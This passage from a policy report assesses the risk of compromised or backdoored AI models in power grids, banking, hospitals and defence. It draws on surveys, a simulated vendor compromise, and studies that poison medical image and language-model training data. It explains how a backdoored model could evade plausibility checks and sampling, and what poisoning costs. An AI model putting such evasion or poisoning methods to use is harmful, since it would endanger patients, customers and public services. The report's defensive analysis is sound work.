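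All of this is voluntary. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) announced the document to water utilities a day after its release. A small utility with little bargaining power would do best to ask first for the off switch, because many customers are likely to want one and the vendor can provide it without revealing secrets.

### When safety systems and operators contain the danger

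Engineers often respond to these concerns by pointing out that a model is rarely the last safeguard. A protective relay disconnects an overloaded line whatever the model forecasts. A robot stops when someone opens the gate to its cage. These safeguards work well if the danger shows up as a measurement outside a fixed limit, the sensor does not depend on the model, and stopping is safe.

People can also catch an output that is obviously wrong. In 2021 the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, announced that someone had raised the setting for sodium hydroxide at the Oldsmar water plant from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator watching the screen saw that the new setting was far too high and reversed it before it could do harm. Later accounts suggest that an employee may have made the change by mistake.

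An attacker who knows about the checks would avoid absurd numbers. Suppose a control room accepts any forecast between 800 and 1,000 megawatts for a January evening, because demand has always been in that range. If real demand is 980 megawatts, a compromised model that forecasts 820 passes the check and leaves the company 160 megawatts short. In general, the attacker looks for the most harmful output that the check will accept. Chen and colleagues' method does this with real past periods. Narrowing the accepted range reduces the possible harm but produces more false alarms, and staff who get too many start to ignore them.

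Safety systems also protect people and equipment better than they protect the service. If a forecast underestimates demand and leaves the grid short of power, automatic devices disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the system running. Thousands of homes can lose power even when the devices work as intended. An assessor who counts them as protection against injury should not also count them as protection against an outage.

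A maintenance or inspection model can do harm by failing to warn of a problem, and no reading crosses a limit until the transformer burns out or the axle breaks. Stewart and colleagues place predictive maintenance in their lowest category of consequences and autonomous grid control in their highest, though they caution that the severity depends on how a utility uses the system. Their ranking seems right for a single bad output, but a fault in a maintenance model could last much longer than one in a grid control model.

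A meter or battery controller that shifts its load by a kilowatt is harmless and well within its limits, but if a million devices running the same model do so at the same moment, the grid has to absorb a gigawatt. Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses that destabilise the grid's frequency or voltage among the risks of AI. Checking each device separately cannot prevent this, so the utility would need a limit on how many devices can change at once, enforced by something other than the shared model.

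In many factories, a machine tool can safely stop at any time, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a crash. Independent sensors and maps therefore matter more for cars than an emergency stop does.

Human operators are a strong check when they have a second, independent source of information and enough time to use it. One of ERCOT's forecasts averages the results of seven models, so a 700-megawatt error in one model would move the average by only 100 megawatts. But if an attacker poisoned training data shared by all seven, they could all be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would make the forecast look more reliable. A simple formula based on last week's demand, or a call to a neighbouring utility, might be less accurate on most days but still be a better check.

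Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, as the joint guidance warns. A utility can find out how much protection its staff provide by running a drill with outputs that are wrong but plausible, such as a forecast that is 15% too low on a cold day. Drills with wildly wrong numbers are less informative because they mostly test whether staff notice obvious errors.

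## Banking, insurance and payments

Finance has better public figures on its dependence on outside suppliers than electricity, water or transport do, largely because British regulators repeatedly survey firms about it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published the latest figures in October 2026 in their survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*.

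### What the British survey measured

The regulators received responses from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The responses are self-reported, and the regulators present the results as evidence only about the firms that took part. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that ten firms accounted for 43% of all the AI systems counted, while almost half of the firms had ten systems or fewer.

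The table compares the results with those of the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which had 118 respondents and also gave some figures for 2022. A high-materiality system is one the firm rates as having a large impact, for instance because it affects many customers or could threaten the firm's solvency.

| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
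|---|---|---|---|
| Outside suppliers' share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Outside suppliers' share of high-materiality systems | No figure | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality systems as a share of all systems | No figure | 16% | About 7% |
| Three largest suppliers' share of cloud relationships (cloud and computing in 2026) | Somewhat above 73% | 73% | 79% |

The 2026 figure that matches the 17% and 33% often quoted from the earlier surveys is 39%. Even these figures are only loosely comparable, because different firms answered each time. The 2026 headline figure of 53% has a different denominator, so comparing it with 17% would misleadingly suggest that dependence had tripled in four years. In 2024 the regulators asked each firm to name its three main cloud providers and counted the names, so the 73% figure is a share of mentions, not of computing supplied.

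Firms seem to have shifted towards buying AI disproportionately for important purposes, which is more worrying than the headline finding. In 2024 they rated 16% of their outside systems as high-materiality, the same proportion as for all systems. In 2026 outside suppliers provided 39% of all systems but 53% of the high-materiality ones, so an outside system was about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be rated high-materiality.

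The kind of AI has changed too. In 2024 the most common type was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and accounted for 32% of uses. A bank can train such a model on its own records with a free library, and then depends mainly on the library's maintainers. By 2026 generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. Very few banks could train a large language model themselves, and a bank that rents one also depends on the developer's training data, staff and computers.

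Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Some 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of outside systems, compared with 77% for their own, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Wraight also reports that 54% had difficulty applying their usual rules for managing model risk to vendors' models.

### Where a corrupted model would show itself

In 2024, outside suppliers provided 64% of AI uses in risk and compliance, a sensitive area. A third of firms used AI to detect fraud. Insurers were the most likely to use AI, with 95% doing so, and high-materiality uses were especially common in general insurance. A firm would notice a corrupted model sooner if someone outside the firm had a reason to complain. The delays in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

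| Function | What an attacker might make the model do | First visible sign | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud screening | Pass payments that carry a trigger | Customers dispute payments | Days to weeks |
| Credit decisions | Approve loans for accomplices | Missed repayments | Months |
| Money-laundering alerts | Give chosen accounts a low score | A police inquiry or another bank's warning | Possibly years |
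| Trading | Misread prices or news | The day's profit and loss | Minutes to a day |
| Insurance pricing | Undercharge for certain risks | Claims exceed forecasts | Months to years |

Money-laundering alerts are probably the worst case because the people who benefit from a missed alert will never report it. An assessor can also easily underestimate the exposure by counting how many alerts staff review. An attacker wants the model to raise no alert, and staff rarely look at accounts that the model has cleared. Suppose an outside model does half of a bank's screening (d = 0.5) and a fault would last 180 days (t = 180). If staff review nearly every alert, the assessor might set the unchecked share, a, at 0.05 and get an exposure of 0.5 × 0.05 × 180, or 4.5 days. But if 98% of cleared accounts go unchecked, the exposure is 0.5 × 0.98 × 180, or about 88 days.

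Some banks sample accounts that a model has cleared. Sampling can detect a model that misses suspicious accounts in general, but it is weak against a targeted backdoor. If an attacker has 20 accounts among a million customers, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 2% chance of including any of them. A few simple rules that run on every account, such as a limit on cash deposits, would be a better second check.

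Fraud screening has better feedback, but a patient attacker can still exploit it. Suppose customers normally report 100 missed frauds a day, and chance moves that figure up or down by about 10 (its standard deviation). A backdoor lets through k extra frauds a day. After n days the excess is k × n, while the chance variation in the running total is only 10√n. If the bank investigates once the excess reaches three times the chance variation, then

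k × n = 3 × 10√n, so n = 900/k².

| Extra frauds a day (k) | Days until the alarm (n) | Total extra frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 5 | 36 | 180 |

If the attacker halves the number of extra frauds per day, the bank therefore takes four times as long to detect the increase, and the total number of extra frauds doubles. Detection would probably be slower in practice, because the calculation assumes that customers report fraud immediately and that the normal level of fraud stays constant. However, every extra fraud must carry the attacker's trigger, so an investigator who looks for what the missed cases have in common might find it before the totals look unusual.

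Firms have so far kept trading decisions under human control. No more than 9% of respondents expected to use AI agents for tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments within a year, and only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Financial Times report. A corrupted risk model may be more dangerous than a corrupted trading model, because a bad trade appears in that evening's accounts, while a model that understates how much a bank could lose in a crash may look fine until the crash happens.

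Shared models add a risk that no single firm's checks can catch. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has examined what could happen when AI agents at many firms react to similar information. Each firm could stay within its own trading limits while all of them sold the same asset at once. European Central Bank researchers found that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when one uses it for credit scoring and another for managing investments, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

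### A simulated compromise of an AI vendor

Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, simulated how the compromise of one AI vendor might spread through a banking system. The simulation has 60 vendors and 220 banks, of which 13 are global giants, 75 regional and 132 small. The average bank uses about 11 vendors, and the largest vendor serves 194 banks. Each simulated day runs through four layers:

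1. Vendors. A compromised vendor has a 10% chance of infecting each other vendor that shares a bank with it. Each infected vendor has an 18% chance of recovering, so an infection lasts about five and a half days on average.
2. Banks. An infected vendor may impair the banks it serves. The chance rises with how much of a bank's AI-driven work passes through that vendor and how much the bank depends on AI overall. Each hit adds between 0.10 and 0.35 to the bank's impairment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
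3. Debts between banks. Once a bank's impairment reaches 0.4, it passes losses to the banks that are financially exposed to it. A bank fails when the incoming losses exceed about 94% of its regulatory capital.
4. Customers. The simulation counts the accounts at affected banks. An optional extension lets customers withdraw their deposits.

In one example scenario, an attacker inserts a poisoned update into the largest vendor's system. For three days, more fraud and laundered payments get through, but no bank records a loss. By the fourth day, about 40% of banks have reached the threshold at which they start passing losses on. The number of infected vendors peaks on day 5, and the number of impaired banks peaks on day 12.

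Leytes ran the simulation 150 times with starting vendors of high, middling and low criticality, a score for how important each vendor is.

| Starting vendor | Vendors infected at peak | Banks impaired at peak | Banks failed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High criticality | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Middling criticality | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Low criticality | 6 | 12 | 0 | About $0 |

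The top group's criticality was about 3.1 times that of the middle group, but the losses it caused were 8.3 times as large. More critical vendors serve more of the giant banks, and the failure of a giant bank damages many others. If real banking systems behave this way, a supervisor who divides attention among vendors in proportion to their size will give the largest too little. Compromising ten random low-criticality vendors at once impaired only about 27 banks and caused almost no loss.

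Leytes calculated the sums from invented data, drawing the vendors, banks and debts from statistical distributions, and warns against reading any figure as a forecast. The most doubtful assumption, in the first layer, is that an infection can spread between vendors just because they serve the same bank. A typical vendor shares a bank with 41 others, so one infected vendor would infect about four more on the first day. In reality, as the paper acknowledges, an intruder would need something like shared code or stolen passwords to move between vendors. Without this assumption, far fewer than 43 vendors would be infected.

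Another assumption probably makes the results too mild. The simulation treats outages, data theft and backdoors alike, and vendors recover from all three within days. That is plausible for an outage, which everybody notices, but a hidden backdoor can't be repaired until someone finds it, which could take months.

Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells banks software for detecting fraud and money laundering and would be a vendor in a network like this one. Leytes therefore knows the business well, but the company has a commercial interest in how regulators measure vendor risk and what they recommend about it. It is unclear in which direction this interest would bias the results. Since the paper comes with its code and data, a critic could change the doubtful assumptions and rerun the analysis in a couple of minutes. A supervisor could also replace the invented links with real ones, which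 European law now requires firms to record.

### What supervisors can demand

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. For contracts that support important functions, the firm must have the right to audit the supplier and a plan for ending the contract. Supervisors also collect reports of serious incidents. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the first annual report under the Act. The water and transport sectors largely lack this kind of record. The report covers technology failures in general, so it does not give a rate for corrupted models.

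DORA also lets European supervisors oversee critical suppliers directly. Britain's critical third parties regime does much the same under a separate law.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers designated | 19, in November 2025 | Four, from 13 July 2026 |
| Who designates them | Three European supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, Orange | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle |
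| What supervisors can do | Demand information, inspect, make recommendations | Demand information, assess resilience, make and enforce rules |
| What remains the firm's job | Managing its own technology risk | Due diligence, risk management and contingency planning |

European supervisors chose the 19 critical technology suppliers from financial firms' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They considered how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. A supplier that refuses to provide information can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. The supervisors' recommendations have less force, but as a last resort national authorities can order financial firms to stop using a supplier.

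In Britain, designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that designation is not authorisation, and that oversight covers only the resilience of services to British financial firms. The Treasury can add more suppliers, and the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* states that the law sets no limit on the number.

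Neither list includes a company that mainly develops AI models. That may change in Europe, where officials indicated at an event in Paris on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably come under direct supervision (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). For now, supervisors can reach such a developer mainly through the banks that buy from it or the cloud company that hosts its model. Similarly, Morgan Lewis (2025) says supervisors may be able to monitor suppliers' suppliers in general by examining how designated companies handle subcontracting.

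The registers record contracts for technology services, so they may miss a model that engineers downloaded for free, as CIP-013 may in electricity.

Supervisors have begun to use AI themselves. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a worldwide survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), included financial authorities and covers their use of AI. A supervisor's model would not be an independent check on a bank's if both came from the same base model.

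### How far vendors' assurances go

Finance is arguably better protected than other sectors. Banks hold capital to absorb losses and can refund a stolen payment, whereas a water utility cannot take back a harmful dose of chlorine. Staff reconcile accounts every day, so missing money usually leaves a trace. Supervisors have long expected banks to have important models checked by people who did not build them. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, the Bank of England judged the British banking system resilient but found that cyber and operational risks had risen significantly.

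Most firms rely on assurance from their vendors, typically a certificate, an auditor's report or a promise in a contract. These describe the vendor's procedures, such as who can change a model and who approves the change. A vendor could follow every procedure and still supply a backdoored model if someone had poisoned a public dataset before the vendor used it. Inspection, by contrast, means examining the component or testing how it behaves. Only about half of the firms that completed the full British survey reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their AI systems.

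Supervisory regimes don't fully close this gap. DORA covers data integrity as well as service availability, so a supervisor could in principle ask how a supplier would detect a tampered model, but outages are easier to define and test. A hosted model that answered every request on time but got a few wrong would pass most continuity tests.

The two arguments are mostly about different quantities, since capital and refunds reduce the harm from a compromise but do little to reduce exposure. On the available evidence, finance is probably better than other sectors at surviving a corrupted model but may be no better at noticing one. Capital also protects the bank more than outsiders. If a model stops flagging a trafficking gang's accounts, the bank may eventually pay a fine, but the gang's victims will already have suffered.

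Members of the British Parliament's Treasury Committee have accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI, a description that Breeden (2026) rejected on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. One practical step would be to ask the ten firms that reported the most AI systems to run surprise drills on their models for detecting fraud and money laundering. Those firms have 43% of the systems in the survey, so even ten drills would replace much of the guesswork about detection times with measurements.

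## Health care

Hospitals, like banks, get many of their models from outside vendors. In 2024, 71% of nonfederal US acute care hospitals used predictive models that ran inside their patient record systems. Of these hospitals, 80% used models from the company that supplied the record system, 52% used models from other companies and 50% had built some themselves. About 57% of all nonfederal acute care hospitals therefore relied on their record-system vendor for at least one predictive model. The figures come from a survey that about half of hospitals answered. Among hospitals in larger groups, 86% used such models, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

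A model's legal category largely determines whether anyone outside the hospital reviews it before use. Software that reads scans needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because it counts as a medical device. A hospital can start using a risk score in patients' records without any such review.

### Devices that FDA authorises

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, about 76% of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Mesko (2026) explains in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that most devices take a route called 510(k). The maker shows that its device is similar to one already on the market, which is quicker than proving the device's worth without that comparison.

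AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 740 manufacturers had at least one AI device by the end of 2025, and 67.8% of them had only one. An attacker who compromised one manufacturer would therefore usually reach only one product. But several manufacturers may have started from the same pretrained model or the same public images, and FDA's list of AI devices records neither. Other public documents add little. They gave no details of the AI for 15.6% of the 1,016 devices on the list in December 2024, and only basic terms for another 28.6%.

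FDA authorisation is also weak evidence of how a device affects patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) linked only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials, and found studies measuring outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three. This makes a compromise harder to detect, because a hospital that never measured how patients fared with the original model cannot tell whether they fare worse with an altered one.

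### Software outside device review

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, administrative software and some software that advises clinicians are not medical devices. Advisory software is exempt only if it does not analyse medical images or signals and lets the clinician review the basis for its advice. Vendors have sold many risk scores on the assumption that they are exempt, although a clinician can hardly review the basis of a score that a large model calculates from hundreds of entries.

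Note-taking assistants listen to a consultation and draft the record of it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) lists them as outside FDA regulation. In 2025, nearly two-thirds of US hospitals using record systems from Epic, the market leader, had such a tool. Among all hospitals, 31.5% had some generative AI in their record system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

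Epic's sepsis score shows that a poor model can go unnoticed for a long time even when nobody is hiding its flaws. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The score missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, yet raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Epic later revised the model. Tampering that made such a score slightly worse for a few patients would be much harder to detect.

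FDA is still working out how to handle generative AI. In July 2025, it deferred identifying devices built on language models to a future update of its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess such devices and monitor them after sale.

### What stands between a model and a patient

The table applies the four questions to hospitals, device makers and drug supply. The delays are rough judgements.

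| Use | What the model does | Usual supplier | Check before harm | When a fault might show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan reading | Marks scans as abnormal or urgent | Device maker | A radiologist | Months to years |
| Risk scores | Ranks patients for attention | Record-system vendor | Nurses' and doctors' own observations | Weeks to years |
| Note-taking | Drafts the record of a visit | Software company, often with a hosted model | The clinician who signs the note | The next visit, or never |
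| Insulin pumps | Adjusts the dose | Device maker | Dose limits and glucose alarms | Minutes to hours |
| Drug inspection | Rejects damaged vials | Equipment maker | Laboratory tests of each batch | Days to months |
| Drug ordering | Predicts how much stock to buy | Wholesaler or software company | Stock counts and spare stock | Days to weeks |

It makes sense to ignore the day count for an insulin pump, because one bad dose could kill the patient. The Health Sector Coordinating Council puts AI-controlled pumps and ventilators in its highest impact category.

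For most of the other uses, exposure depends on whether a clinician forms an independent view. If a model sorts scans into urgent and routine, for example, radiologists may read the routine pile faster because they trust the sorting. The unchecked share, a, is then well above zero even though a person reads every scan. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through cases with or without a language model. Physicians who used the model were no more accurate, and those who saw its suggestions tended to settle on fewer diagnoses. If a model can narrow the diagnoses a physician considers, the physician is a weaker check on it than "oversight" implies.

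There seems to be no public record of which outside models drug makers and wholesalers use. US rules require manufacturers to test samples from every batch before release, so a compromised inspection model could not easily hide a wrong dose. It could still pass a few cracked vials that were not in the sample. A compromised ordering model is more worrying because three wholesalers handle most US drug distribution, and one bad forecast could leave many hospitals short at once. Pharmacists would probably notice the shortage within days, but a factory may need weeks to make more of the drug. An assessor should count those weeks under harm, h, since replacing the model would not shorten them.

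### Poisoned medical images

Researchers who develop models for chest X-rays have relied heavily on a few public datasets, including ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital. ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 images from about 30,000 patients. A program produced its labels by searching radiologists' reports for the names of diseases, so some labels were wrong, and a few deliberately altered labels might go unnoticed among the errors. Device makers can also buy images from hospitals, and nobody seems to have counted how many authorised devices were developed using public images.

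*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of data poisoning in medical AI. It draws on 41 security studies and constructs eight attack scenarios, but includes no experiments of its own. The basis for its most quotable figures varies widely.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough | Other researchers' laboratory experiments |
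| The attack usually works on at least 60% of inputs with the trigger | Other researchers' laboratory experiments |
| Detection takes 6 to 12 months, sometimes years | Abtahi and colleagues' estimate |
| One poisoned base model could affect 50 to 200 institutions | Abtahi and colleagues' scenario |
| Poisoning records through fake patients would cost $20,000 to $200,000 | Abtahi and colleagues' scenario, in which they have low confidence |

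The first two figures fit the earlier finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. However, many of the image experiments used everyday photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about X-rays.

In one scenario, a hospital employee slips about 250 altered images into the archive used for the continuing training of a pneumonia detector, which then starts to miss the disease in one group of patients. This is plausible for a model that the hospital trains itself, because the employee needs no special access. It is less plausible for a purchased device, because most authorised devices do not keep learning from each hospital's images.

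In the fake-patient scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. AI note-taking assistants record what they say, and the hospital later trains its other models on those records. The attack requires no break-in, but hundreds of paid strangers would have to keep it secret, and an attacker with that much money could probably find one dishonest employee instead.

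### Poisoned medical text

Alber, Yang and colleagues published a well-known experiment on medical language models in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work, the researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a public collection of text that developers use to train language models. They had an AI model write false medical articles, added these to the collection and examined the models trained on it.

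In one test, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning, but that figure includes mistakes a clean model would also make. The attack also increased harmful content on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted.

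Artsi and colleagues report that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. Most medical benchmarks consist of multiple-choice exam questions. A model can apparently still answer these correctly while giving worse advice in its own words, so a hospital should not accept a vendor's exam scores as evidence that nobody has poisoned the model.

About 27% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources. The researchers also showed that an attacker could hide false articles in a web page's code, where human visitors would not see them. They estimated that poisoning a model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, costing less than $100 to write.

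That estimate assumes that the attacker needs to poison the same share of the text at any scale. Research on backdoors suggests that fewer articles might be enough, but a backdoor is easier to teach a model than false claims about vaccines. Clean text doesn't mention the attacker's secret phrase, while thousands of accurate articles contradict the false claims.

The team also built a defence, a program that picks out the medical claims in a model's answer and compares them with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. It runs on ordinary computers and works with any model, including a hosted one. Before installing it, a hospital would want to know how often it flags correct statements. It would not stop a note-taking assistant from recording the wrong allergy, because no medical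 database contains what the patient said.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that, for tools that look up documents or act as agents, malicious instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. This seems right, because an attacker can send a hospital a document today, but would have to wait for someone to train a model on a poisoned article and for the hospital to adopt that model.

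### Component lists for devices

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, applies to medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must give FDA a software bill of materials that lists commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components, and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. FDA's guidance also asks makers to state how long each component will have support and to share the list with users. The law covers applications made since 29 March 2023, so a scanner that FDA authorised in 2019 may still have no list.

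The statute requires a list of software components but does not mention training data or base models. A maker could therefore list the library that loads a model and leave out where the model came from. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices does ask makers to describe their training data, name any pretrained model and the data behind it, and consider data poisoning as a threat. But guidance does not bind makers, and what they tell FDA does not automatically reach hospitals.

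Risk scores in health record systems come under a different rule. Since January 2025, federal certification has required vendors of these systems to show users certain facts about their predictive models, including the data used to train them. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping this requirement, so an assessor should ask for the information now and keep a copy.

### The health sector's own guidance

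The Health Sector Coordinating Council is a coalition of US health care organisations and companies that advises the government. It previewed its work on outside AI suppliers in November 2025, according to TechInformed, and published the full guide in April 2026. The council's *Health Sector Publishes AI Cybersecurity Governance Framework* (2026) followed in May and tells organisations to use the two voluntary documents together.

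The April guide describes how AI gets into hospitals without a purchase. Many organisations that made an inventory found that a firmware update had added AI to a device, or that the record system's vendor had switched on a new AI feature, without anyone assessing the risk. The council therefore recommends asking vendors for a software list and an AI bill of materials that show which AI features a product has and which are on.

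The council's suggested contract terms would require vendors to give 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and 72 hours' notice of security patches, and to report security incidents within a day or two. The hospital could delay or reject an update, and the vendor would have to help it return to the previous version. The council suggests that small rural hospitals, which have as little bargaining power as small utilities, begin with a short set of baseline questions.

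The guide's impact ratings should be more cautious. It rates AI that advises clinicians as "medium" impact when they make the final decision, because people review every output and catch the errors. That rating assumes a low value of a, which the hospital has probably never measured. The guide also leaves out AI that hospitals build themselves. Half of the hospitals with predictive models have built some of them in-house, and these may well depend on downloaded models and libraries.

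### Slow, scattered harm

An attack on a diagnostic model can be hard to detect because a patient whose cancer the model misses usually feels no different that day. The tumour may be found a year later at another hospital, where nobody knows which software read the first scan. Doctors also miss some cancers, so each case can be explained without suspecting an attack. Abtahi and colleagues add that if an attack harms one ethnic group, staff may mistake the harm for a familiar inequality in care.

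Pooling records from several hospitals can shorten the wait. Suppose each hospital normally has b missed cancers a month, a compromised model adds k more, and H hospitals pool their records. The calculation used for bank fraud, with a chance variation of about √(H × b × n) after n months, then gives

n = 9b / (H × k²).

The table uses invented values, with b at 2, k at 0.5 and 12 months before a missed cancer comes to light.

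| Hospitals that pool records | Months of extra cases needed | Total wait in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 84 |
| 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 20 | 3.6 | About 16 |

One hospital would take seven years, while twenty would take about 16 months. Adding more hospitals would hardly shorten the wait further, because nearly all of what remains is the time the cancers take to appear.

Counting missed cancers separately for each group of patients also helps. If all the extra missed cancers are in a group that normally accounts for a quarter of the total, b for that group is 0.5 and a single hospital needs 18 months of cases instead of 72. But the investigators have to examine the right group, and they get more false alarms as they examine more groups.

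Hospitals need a way to detect errors in the models that read scans before missed cancers become apparent. Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models on the same cases and watching for changes in how often they disagree. Some disagreement is normal, since radiologists on expert panels disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. But if disagreement rose suddenly for one group of patients, or one vendor's model began to disagree with all the others, the hospital would have reason to reread the scans. Nobody has tested the proposal in a clinic, and it would fail if the models were all built on the same poisoned base model.

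Privacy law makes pooling patient data harder but does not forbid it. Abtahi and colleagues note that US and European rules allow some analysis across patients for health care operations and security, but that most institutions avoid doing it on a large scale for fear of breaking the rules.

The FDA has hired ECRI, a non-profit research organisation, to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, according to the Taiwanese news report *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026). Participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data, ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory, and a public website will show the results. The project aims to find poor performance and bias, but the data could also reveal sabotage. Twelve months may be too short to reveal missed cancers and better suited to errors that show up within weeks, such as an overlooked fracture.

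The project covers medical devices, so it probably won't cover most risk scores and note-taking assistants. Hospitals depend on their own monitoring for those. In 2024, 79% of hospitals with predictive models monitored at least some of them after installation, and 18% did not know whether they did. A hospital can make any later investigation much easier by recording which version of a model was running when each patient came in. If missed cases rise at the hospitals that installed an update in March but not at those that waited until June, investigators can start by examining the update.

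## Defence and intelligence

Hospitals can pool their records to find a faulty model, but an intelligence agency often cannot tell outsiders that it uses a model. Most of the public evidence on defence and intelligence institutions comes from the United States, where auditors, judges and serving officers have named and described particular systems. The administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War since September 2025, so court papers use the newer name.

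### Uses and sources

Most of the examples in the table come from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an April review of how federal agencies buy AI, and *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy engineering officer. The cyber defence example comes from news reports cited in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The last column is a judgement about what an attacker might want.

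| Use | Public example | What a compromised model might do |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery analysis | The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Maven finds possible targets for people to assess | Leave out chosen vehicles or sites |
| Targeting | The Army's Cyclops helps the crew of the XM-30 combat vehicle aim | Fail to recognise a vehicle that carries a certain mark |
| Logistics and maintenance | The Air Force predicts when aircraft will need repairs | Report a worn part as sound |
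| Planning | The Pentagon's Agent Network project develops AI agents for battle management | Favour plans that suit the enemy |
| Cyber defence | The National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 | Overlook a flaw that the attacker wants to exploit |
| Office work | GenAI.mil offers AI tools to staff at all classification levels | Put errors into summaries that busy officers trust |

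Intelligence agencies also use machine translation to sort foreign-language material that their linguists have no time to read, although public documents give few details.

The commercial models come from a few developers. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. Much of this technology arrives inside another company's product. Claude, Anthropic's language model, reached the Pentagon through partner companies' platforms, and contractors built it into their own software. Allies buy some of the same products. NATO, for example, bought the Maven Smart System from the data company Palantir in 2025.

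Open-weight models suit closed networks because an agency can copy the file once and run it without a connection to the supplier. Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced plans in 2024 to spend about $700 million on data labelling, which makes Lohn's example of a bribed data collector who relabels fighter jets more plausible. Defence and intelligence systems also rely mostly on the same public code libraries that banks and hospitals use.

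### What sets these users apart

The motive for planting a backdoor is clearest in defence and intelligence, because the likely attackers are foreign intelligence services. Such a service can also spend years getting someone hired at a data-labelling company.

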